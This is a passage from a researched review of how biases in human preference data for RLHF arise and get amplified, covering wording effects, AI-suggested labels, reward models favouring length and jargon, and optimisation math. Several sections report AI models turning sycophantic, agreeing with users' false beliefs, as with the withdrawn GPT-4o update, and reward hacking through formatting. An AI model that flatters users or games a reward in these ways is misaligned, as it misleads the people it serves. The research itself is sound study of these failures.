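A direct test would have to present the same material in different orders. For example, researchers could give people ten unrelated questions with answers, make one answer bad, and place it at random near the beginning or the end. If people rated the whole set lower when the bad answer came near the end, that would show a recency effect. Real conversations are harder to rearrange because each turn depends on the ones before it.

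### Two wordings of one request

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if a government should "forbid" something or "allow" it. Kern and colleagues note that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two datasets that developers can use for training: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings discussed earlier.

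The researchers first looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, they required a similarity of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

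By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs found a rate of 54.9%.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. The ratings in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. They include the scores of 10, 50 and 100 that one person gave the reply to "Hello". Another person gave the same accurate explanation of geocaching rules 89 and then 15, and a third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

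These cases show that people can contradict themselves dramatically, but not how often they do, because the researchers selected pairs with large differences. They also don't show whether wording sways people, since the wording didn't change.

PluriHarms allows a test of wording because it includes seven pairs of similar prompts, each rated by about a hundred people. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests.

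| Equivalent pair | People | Average harm rating, first and second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In 47 of the 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%), the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as direct evidence that people were responding to surface wording, but the averages support that for only one of the three prompt pairs. A more alarming wording should push most people's ratings in the same direction, as the first reactor prompt apparently did. On the security pair, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, yet the average moved by about one point, so the increases and decreases must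 have nearly cancelled out. That looks more like the instability in PRISM than like an effect of wording. To tell the two apart, the study would have needed some people to rate the same wording twice.

The reactor prompts also may not have been equivalent. One was a request for steps to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A careful reader could think the first sounds more like sabotage. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that any difference in wording might be meaningful.

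The four pairs that weren't equivalent avoid part of this problem, because one prompt in each should have seemed worse. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), people rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

Ghafouri and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the change was statistically significant for one pair. But only two participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on either pair, which is hard to reconcile with the large average shift. The delivery game described earlier, in which researchers changed the question itself, more directly tests what developers control, although it was also small.

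### What the 18.6% measures

Ghafouri and colleagues defined "inconsistent" differently in the filtering that changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts in PluriHarms. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings are about as scattered within a theme as across themes.

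The ratio doesn't involve rewording or repetition. Prompts about privacy can range from harmless to dangerous, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them may get a high ratio, while one who treats the whole theme as forbidden gets a low one. The annotator with the low ratio will also give higher harm ratings, which may help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

The researchers simulated panels of five annotators to see what filtering would do, with a rating of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, but they do show that a small panel's verdict can depend on who is on it. Developers couldn't easily predict who would count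 as inconsistent, because age, politics, education and the other traits the researchers tested explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

### Labels an AI has already suggested

The largest shifts come from experiments in which people see a suggested answer first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Workers could apply any of 20 labels, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options.

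When people worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of them. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. The number of excerpts given one label, for people who based their decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, but workers felt more confident.

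The suggestions may have caused some of this shift by helping people rather than anchoring them. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone probably missed a few that applied, and a suggestion would have reminded them. Agreement among unassisted workers was only low to medium, so their majority labels aren't a reliable answer key, and the assisted labels are even less suitable. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the assisted labels, its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers hadn't changed.

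In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures supposedly extracted by an AI from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. People caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of a table, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Everyone saw the supposed AI figures, so the experiment can't show how many people would have made the same mistakes without them. The difficulty of the rules may explain much of why people caught so few errors of the last kind.

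In this study, people rejected fewer figures if they then had to enter the correct figure themselves, and people who liked AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers had no clear effect, and people who began with three wrong suggestions reviewed the remaining seven much like people who began with three correct ones.

A review by Beck and colleagues cites a 2010 study in which annotators' errors tended to be random when they labeled on their own, but more systematic when they worked from pre-filled labels. Studies from 2012 and 2014 suggested that pre-filling gave good data, but they judged quality by how often annotators agreed. Annotators who see the same suggestion will agree more often even when it is wrong.

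None of these tasks involved choosing between two chatbot answers. The nearest equivalent would be showing annotators which answer an AI system prefers before they decide. Choosing between answers is often as subjective as the labeling in the New York experiment, so a large shift in annotators' choices seems likely. A reward model trained on those choices would partly learn the AI system's preferences, though its developers would believe the data reflected human preferences.

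### What shuffling removes

Randomizing the order works well against order effects, but only if each annotator gets a different order. In the translation data studied by Mathur and colleagues, everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order. When one worker scored each translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had just read the same preceding translation. If each had seen a different order, the effect would have largely averaged out.

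Mathur and colleagues don't expect the shared order to affect the ranking of translation systems much, because each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often. But scores for individual translations remain biased, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using them to train automatic metrics. The warning also applies to reward models, because they learn from judgments of individual answers.

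Shuffling the order of the two answers in a comparison leaves only a small error from position bias in the fitted reward gap. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose answer A if position had no effect, but position is strong enough to turn an even split into 60:40. Annotators then choose A in 77.8% of comparisons when it is in the favoured position and 60.9% when it isn't, or 69.3% on average. The fitted reward gap falls from 0.847 to 0.815, or about 4%.

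Balancing doesn't work as well for wording and layout. A developer could ask half the annotators how "harmful" a prompt is and the other half how "dangerous" it is, and would learn how much the choice of word matters. But the average would combine answers to two different questions and would still depend on the wording. In the tweet experiment, averaging the two orders of the two-screen layout gives 28.9% hate speech, while the one-screen layout gives 26.8%, so someone still has to decide which layout matches the intended question.

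The order of turns in a conversation, like its length, is part of what annotators rate, so shuffling can't remove its effect. If a strong ending raises ratings, the reward model can learn to favour strong endings.

Suggested labels need a different remedy, because everyone who judges an item usually sees the same suggestion. Developers can hide the suggestion until annotators have recorded their own judgments. They can also withhold suggestions on a random share of items and show deliberately wrong ones on other items whose right answer is known. If people accept a wrong suggestion more often than they make the same mistake without a suggestion, the difference measures how many errors the suggestion caused.

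## Whether training enlarges the biases in human choices

Asking annotators better questions and shuffling the order of answers can reduce the bias in their choices, but a chatbot can still end up more biased than the people whose choices trained it. The reward model may learn something the annotators didn't mean, and optimization may make the chatbot almost always do something they only slightly preferred. Even a developer who treats annotators' choices as preferences has reason to remove this added bias. For example, if annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the reward model predicts 80%, lowering the prediction to 60% corrects the model's error without overruling the annotators.

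### Reward models that disagree with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for added bias in five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to show more of the feature, then rewrite the result to show less. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any quirks of the rewriting should affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, scored the same pairs.

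The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose responses with more of a feature (correlation of −0.12), while the reward models tended to favor them (+0.36).

The gap between people and reward models varied widely from one bias to another. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. But the reward models followed people closely on lists, and they favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Three chatbots acting as judges favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. A developer who replaces annotators with AI judges could therefore add a bias towards sycophancy that the annotators did not show.

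These percentages can exaggerate amplification. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so if six in ten people prefer the longer answer in every pair, an accurate reward model will score the longer one higher every time. A majority vote among three such people would pick it only about 65% of the time. The reward model would look far more biased than the people, even though it had learned their preferences perfectly. But this can't explain the result for length, because the percentages for people and reward models were on opposite sides of 50%.

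The people also often disagreed with each other. The reported agreement rate implies that all three agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority, so some of the 39.4% is probably noise in their judgments. But random noise would have pulled the human figure toward 50%, not down to 33.7%.

The length pairs resemble the comparison of plain and padded answers proposed earlier. People mostly rejected the padding, which is some evidence that they don't like extra words for their own sake. However, the rewriting could also make the prose worse. In one example, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training", which a reader might dislike at any length.

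The training data partly explains the reward models' behaviour. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. Jargon often comes with expertise, so a reward model could learn to score the vocabulary highly when the content is what made the answer better. The bias towards length is harder to explain, because length had about the same correlation with choices in the training sample as in the controlled pairs. The reward models apparently didn't just copy that bias from the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues narrowed several of these gaps by retraining the reward models on counterexamples.

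### Bias from a few hundred comparisons, or from none

Some of a reward model's tendencies predate its training on preference data, because it usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten public reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals and achievement. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, and the top answer was "Love" for one and "Freedom" for the other.

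Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot use, but annotators can't have caused a difference between two reward models that learned from the same choices.

A small amount of preference data can also have a disproportionately large effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example containing the format they wanted to study from a dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in their formatting and the formatted one always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the formatted answer higher in 200 test pairs for each format.

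| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The biased pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, which is no more than a few hundred pairs. They had such a large effect partly because they always favoured the format, and the rest of the data contained no examples of it that could contradict them. Real annotators favour formatting less consistently, but in many more comparisons. The table also doesn't show how large the bonus for formatting was, since even a tiny difference in score counts as a win.

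When Zhang and colleagues used such reward models to train chatbots, the chatbots used more bold text and lists, even with the reward model whose data contained neither. The effect was stronger in online training, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, than in offline training, which uses one fixed batch. An online version used about as much formatting after 20,000 training examples as an offline version did after 60,000. The researchers explain that adding bold text is easier than improving the content, and they argue that format biases can cause problems in training even if people do like the formatting.

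### How a 60:40 split becomes 98:2

Optimization can enlarge a preference even when the reward model has learned it exactly. For any prompt, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus τ × KL has a known form:

probability of an answer ∝ its starting probability × e^(r/τ)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as of 2026, so the formula is a reasonable guide to the probabilities that training moves toward.

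In the earlier example, a 60:40 split between two equally good answers gave the longer one a reward 0.405 higher. If the chatbot starts out writing each answer half the time and τ = 0.1, the longer answer's weight is e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, times the shorter one's. Training therefore raises its probability from 50% to 58/(58 + 1), or about 98%.

| KL coefficient τ | Weight of long answer relative to short | Probability of long answer |
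|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

Developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). In the paper's example, setting τ to 0.1 turns an 80:20 split among annotators into a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot reproduces the annotators' split only if τ is 1 and it was equally likely to give either answer before training.

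That doesn't make τ = 1 the right setting. When 60% of annotators pick the right year for the bridge, we would much rather have a chatbot that gives that year 98% of the time than one that gives it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that giving extra weight to the majority can help when disagreement is random error, since it works like a majority vote.

The case is less clear when the split reflects taste. A chatbot that always writes the long answer gives 60% of people the length they prefer, while one that mixes long and short answers 60:40 at random does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So someone who treats choices as preferences could defend the 98%, at least if the chatbot knows nothing about the person asking. But the same 40% of people would almost never get the length they prefer. This kind of exclusion matters more on political questions, and Slocum and colleagues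 argue that a chatbot should reflect the range of public views on how to reduce income inequality instead of nearly always giving the most popular one.

Their remedy changes the optimization, not the human choices. The KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point and also keeps its answers varied, and they give each effect its own coefficient. In principle, a developer can then match the split in annotators' choices without removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their experiments, quality began to fall when they increased variety too much, and a middle setting worked best.

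Length raises a further problem because it has no natural limit. If the reward model adds 0.405 for every extra 100 words, an answer 300 words longer gets about 190,000 times the weight at τ = 0.1. Annotators may never have compared answers of that length, and the French votes described earlier suggest that extra length matters less once answers are long. A reward model that misses this levelling off can lead the chatbot to write much longer answers than annotators wanted.

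The result also depends on the starting policy. If the chatbot initially writes the long answer 10% of the time, the same reward gap raises this to 87%, not 98%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats the starting policy as a separate source of bias. Even at τ = 1, a chatbot that initially writes the long answer 90% of the time ends at 93%, although only 60% of annotators preferred it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the starting policy and the human target. Actual training also stops short of the optimum, so the 98% is a limit under these assumptions, not a forecast.

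### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to questions in which the user states a false belief. Each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. They measure the strength of optimization by 1/τ, and in terms of τ their main result is

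change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/τ)) / average of e^(r/τ)

The covariance and the average are taken over answers from the starting policy. In words, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than corrections. If p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections, the new rate is

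p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

At τ = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.405 in favour of agreement raises the rate at which a chatbot agrees with a false belief from 20% to about 94%. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident regardless of what the user believes, because it then almost never agrees with a false belief. But the model has to be very confident, since one that starts by agreeing 1% of the time still ends at 37%.

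The paper traces the reward gap to annotators' choices using mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, it takes the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, then averages these over all the pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this "bias statistic" equals the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections. When it is positive, a small amount of optimization increases sycophancy.

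Counting how often agreeing answers win can give the wrong sign for the average difference in reward. For example, agreeing answers might win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They would win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning would be 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595), or about −0.09, so they would get a lower reward on average.

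The bias statistic predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak. At τ = 0.1, the absurd answers in this example get almost no weight, while the other agreeing answers get 58 times the weight of a correction. Agreement therefore becomes more common even though the statistic is negative. Shapira and colleagues warn that strong optimization can reverse the direction, and give an example in which a few corrections with very high rewards outweigh everything else. Since developers usually choose a small τ, an auditor should calculate both the statistic and the average weights at that τ.

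Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis led by Mrinank Sharma as evidence that annotators favour agreement. It found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as it should be if shared mistakes matter much. A company could test this by having other people judge the same answers.

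They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = τ × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

With the reward gap of 0.405, the weight ratio is about 58, so the penalty is 0.1 × ln 58, or 0.405. This cancels the gap, so the chatbot still agrees 20% of the time. The resulting policy is closer in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have reached than any other policy that doesn't increase agreement.

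Someone who takes choices as given would think the penalty goes too far. At τ = 1, annotators' 60:40 preference would raise agreement from 20% to 27%, and the penalty also removes that increase. It doesn't reduce sycophancy already present in the starting model. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which users' beliefs are false, and training might produce forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues leave testing the penalty to later work.

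Their experiments test the earlier steps. They used factual questions with either a hint of the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

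The researchers next had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is largely expected, since the same reward model did the scoring both times, but it shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how sycophancy changes in another's. A chatbot trained with full RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

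The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than it looks. Instructions to agree may produce a warmer or more confident style, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length, so the reward models may have favoured the style rather than the agreement. In one of the sample prompts, the user also asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that wouldn't be a mistake.

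### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI used user approval to help train the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and to help decide whether to launch it. The update combined the reward signal from thumbs ratings, described earlier, with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. Users who gave thumbs ratings were judging answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

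OpenAI's checks before launch were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Results from its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The trial with a small group of users measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

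Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and it later withdrew the update. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a mistake in interpreting ratings quickly reached many people.

This episode doesn't clearly separate the users' bias from what training added. Users in the trial liked the finished model. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. User feedback also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update, so one kind of feedback counted against another. Whether users were wrong to like the agreement is a separate question, but OpenAI concluded that it was responsible for interpreting their feedback correctly. It now says it will treat such behaviour in a model as a reason to block a launch.

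A later case is better evidence that the reward itself introduced a bias. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem with neither word. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

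OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the chatbot's own answers then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. The company had rewarded goblins without knowing it, so removing them didn't overrule a preference that users had expressed, whereas withdrawing the GPT-4o update meant setting aside favourable ratings.

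## Whether choice data can separate errors from preferences

OpenAI could tell that users hadn't asked for goblins, because it traced them to a reward it had written itself. It is harder to tell whether people's own choices contain a mistake, because the same choices always fit more than one account of what the person wanted. Developers already have choice data in bulk and would like to use it to find these mistakes, but they also need some assumption or evidence from outside the data.

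### Two annotators with the same choices

Suppose researchers have measured the quality q of each answer separately, and have used padded answers to confirm that extra words win votes even when they add no information. With length L in hundreds of words, they fit this formula to the choices:

log-odds of choosing A over B = q(A) − q(B) + γ × (L(A) − L(B))

The estimated value of γ is 0.25. Rosa, a hypothetical annotator, enjoys long answers, and every 100 extra words are worth 0.25 to her. Karl, another hypothetical annotator, gets nothing from extra words, but he assumes that a longer answer took more work, so he overrates it by 0.25 per 100 extra words. The formula gives Rosa and Karl the same probability of choosing A for every possible pair of answers.

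Let v be the value of 100 extra words to an annotator, and let b be the error those words add to the annotator's judgment. Any number of choices can determine only the sum, v + b = γ. A developer who initially thought Karl's explanation was twice as likely as Rosa's would still think so after seeing a million choices.

The division matters once training starts. If one answer is 300 words longer than its rival and 0.5 lower in quality, Rosa and Karl both choose the longer one 56% of the time, so it gets a reward 0.25 higher. With τ = 0.1, training would take a chatbot from writing each answer half the time to writing the longer one 92% of the time. Rosa would be better off by her own standards, but Karl would nearly always get the answer that is worse by his.

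*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who learn as they go. The simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own chance of success, and gradually favours those that seem to work. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of the failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of 70% (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the picks can't tell the two users apart, however long the record. The researchers trained standard classifiers on 10,000 simulated histories of each kind, and they were right 50% of the time.

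### Why behaviour fits any reward

The problem is much more general than length. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, the procedure that turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and tries to work out p and R.

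Their first theorem is that any reward R is compatible with any behaviour π. The proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π.

That planner is rather artificial, but a second construction starts from a sensible one. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(X) = p(−X). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

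If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational. A rational person who wants R therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational person who wants the reverse. For an annotator who always picks the longer answer, the constructions give at least three explanations:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator decides | What a chatbot trained on that reward would write |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks what they want most | Long answers |
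| Short answers | Picks what they want least | Short answers |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer one from habit | Anything |

Watching the annotator in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the annotator would do in every situation. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an AI system does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward compatible with the annotator's behaviour.

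When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner p and a reward R, and argue that it doesn't pick out the right pair. The policy π can be computed from p and R, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for π alone. But a planner that always follows π, paired with a reward of zero, needs a program hardly longer than the one for π, which makes this pair one of the simplest explanations available. The anti-rational explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the rational one.

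The explanation that people would accept is probably longer than these because it has to specify the size of every bias, and biases are irregular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results on simplicity also depend on the programming language, since an unreasonable language could be designed to write the right pair as a single character.

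Despite the theorem, people work out what others want every day, and nobody believes that annotators pick the answers they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply. These are beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) compares them to labelled examples in machine learning. One assumption it gives is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

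The weak assumption that annotators mostly try to choose the better answer, and mostly succeed, is enough to rule out the absurd explanations in the last two rows of the table. But Rosa and Karl both satisfy that assumption, since Karl is fairly rational and has one modest bias. To decide between them, a developer needs a more specific assumption about length, which is what people disagree about.

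### What a trip to the donut store reveals

Researchers can infer more from choices when they make specific assumptions about people's errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for two kinds of error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 today. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the order reverses, because the $110 is now worth about $3.44 (110/32) and the $100 about $3.23 (100/31).

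Their example is a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. Under the usual assumptions this is odd, because the other branch was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she set out for the cafe without foreseeing the temptation. Beth foresees it and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the store.

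The researchers wrote a program that considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, and calculates how probable each one is given the route a person takes. They gave it three trips by one person, who ate donuts on two of them and took the long route to the cafe on the other. A model that allows only for random error infers that this person prefers donuts. The program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, because someone who takes a detour around a donut store is probably trying to avoid donuts.

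The researchers compared the program with human judges. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. That is too close to half to show that most people would agree, but it shows that many don't simply count visits. In another experiment, where the person might have had false beliefs, each participant explained one of the two routes in their own words. For each route, the program and the participants agreed on the three most likely types of explanation.

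A program can agree with human judges and still be wrong about someone's preferences, and Evans and colleagues call for better standards. The researchers also built in the assumption that impatience is an error. They defined the person's preference as the value of each meal before discounting, so the program had to treat the pull of a nearby donut as a departure from what the person wanted. Someone who thinks enjoying a donut now is a good reason to eat one could take the same calculation and conclude that the person preferred donuts on two days out of three.

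The method works because people with different combinations of taste and error take different routes, at least sometimes. Rosa and Karl never choose differently, so the same program would return the probabilities the developer had given them at the start. Choice data is more promising for separating false beliefs from preferences, since false beliefs may affect only some comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method, proposed by Gong and Zhang in 2020, that infers both the reward and people's mistaken beliefs about how their environment works.

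### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to choose the biases in advance, but Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If a program wrongly assumes that the student is just impatient, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI system could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

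The researchers simulated people moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and each type also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned how a simulated person turned rewards into moves, and the researchers worked backward from the moves to the rewards.

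Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" had to add assumptions. It always assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes, and it tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, the program was given the true rewards in 7,000 mazes and had to infer them in another 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards but assumed that people are close to rational, so the network that modeled their planning started out as a perfect planner and was adjusted from there. The table shows how well someone would do by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 kinds of simulated people.

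| Approach | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume rationality with random error, as the Bradley-Terry model does | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn biases and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than either fixed assumption, but only with outside help. The version without that help inferred almost useless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. For people who planned perfectly, this version correctly predicted 72.4% of their moves in new mazes with the same rewards, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from perfect planning. A reward model's accuracy on new choices therefore doesn't show that it has separated errors from preferences.

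Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using an imprecise network. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning formula recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learned networks recovered less than 90%. Networks have improved since 2019, so the loss from imprecision may now be smaller. The exact formula also recovered only 8.7% when people planned well but acted with random error.

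Questions with known answers are a bit like mazes with known rewards. A developer could have annotators compare thousands of answers to factual questions, learn how length or confidence misleads them, and use the result to interpret their other choices. This would work only if annotators make the same mistakes on both kinds of question. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, an annotator might be misled by length when judging answers about tax law but not when judging condolence letters.

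### When the bias model is wrong

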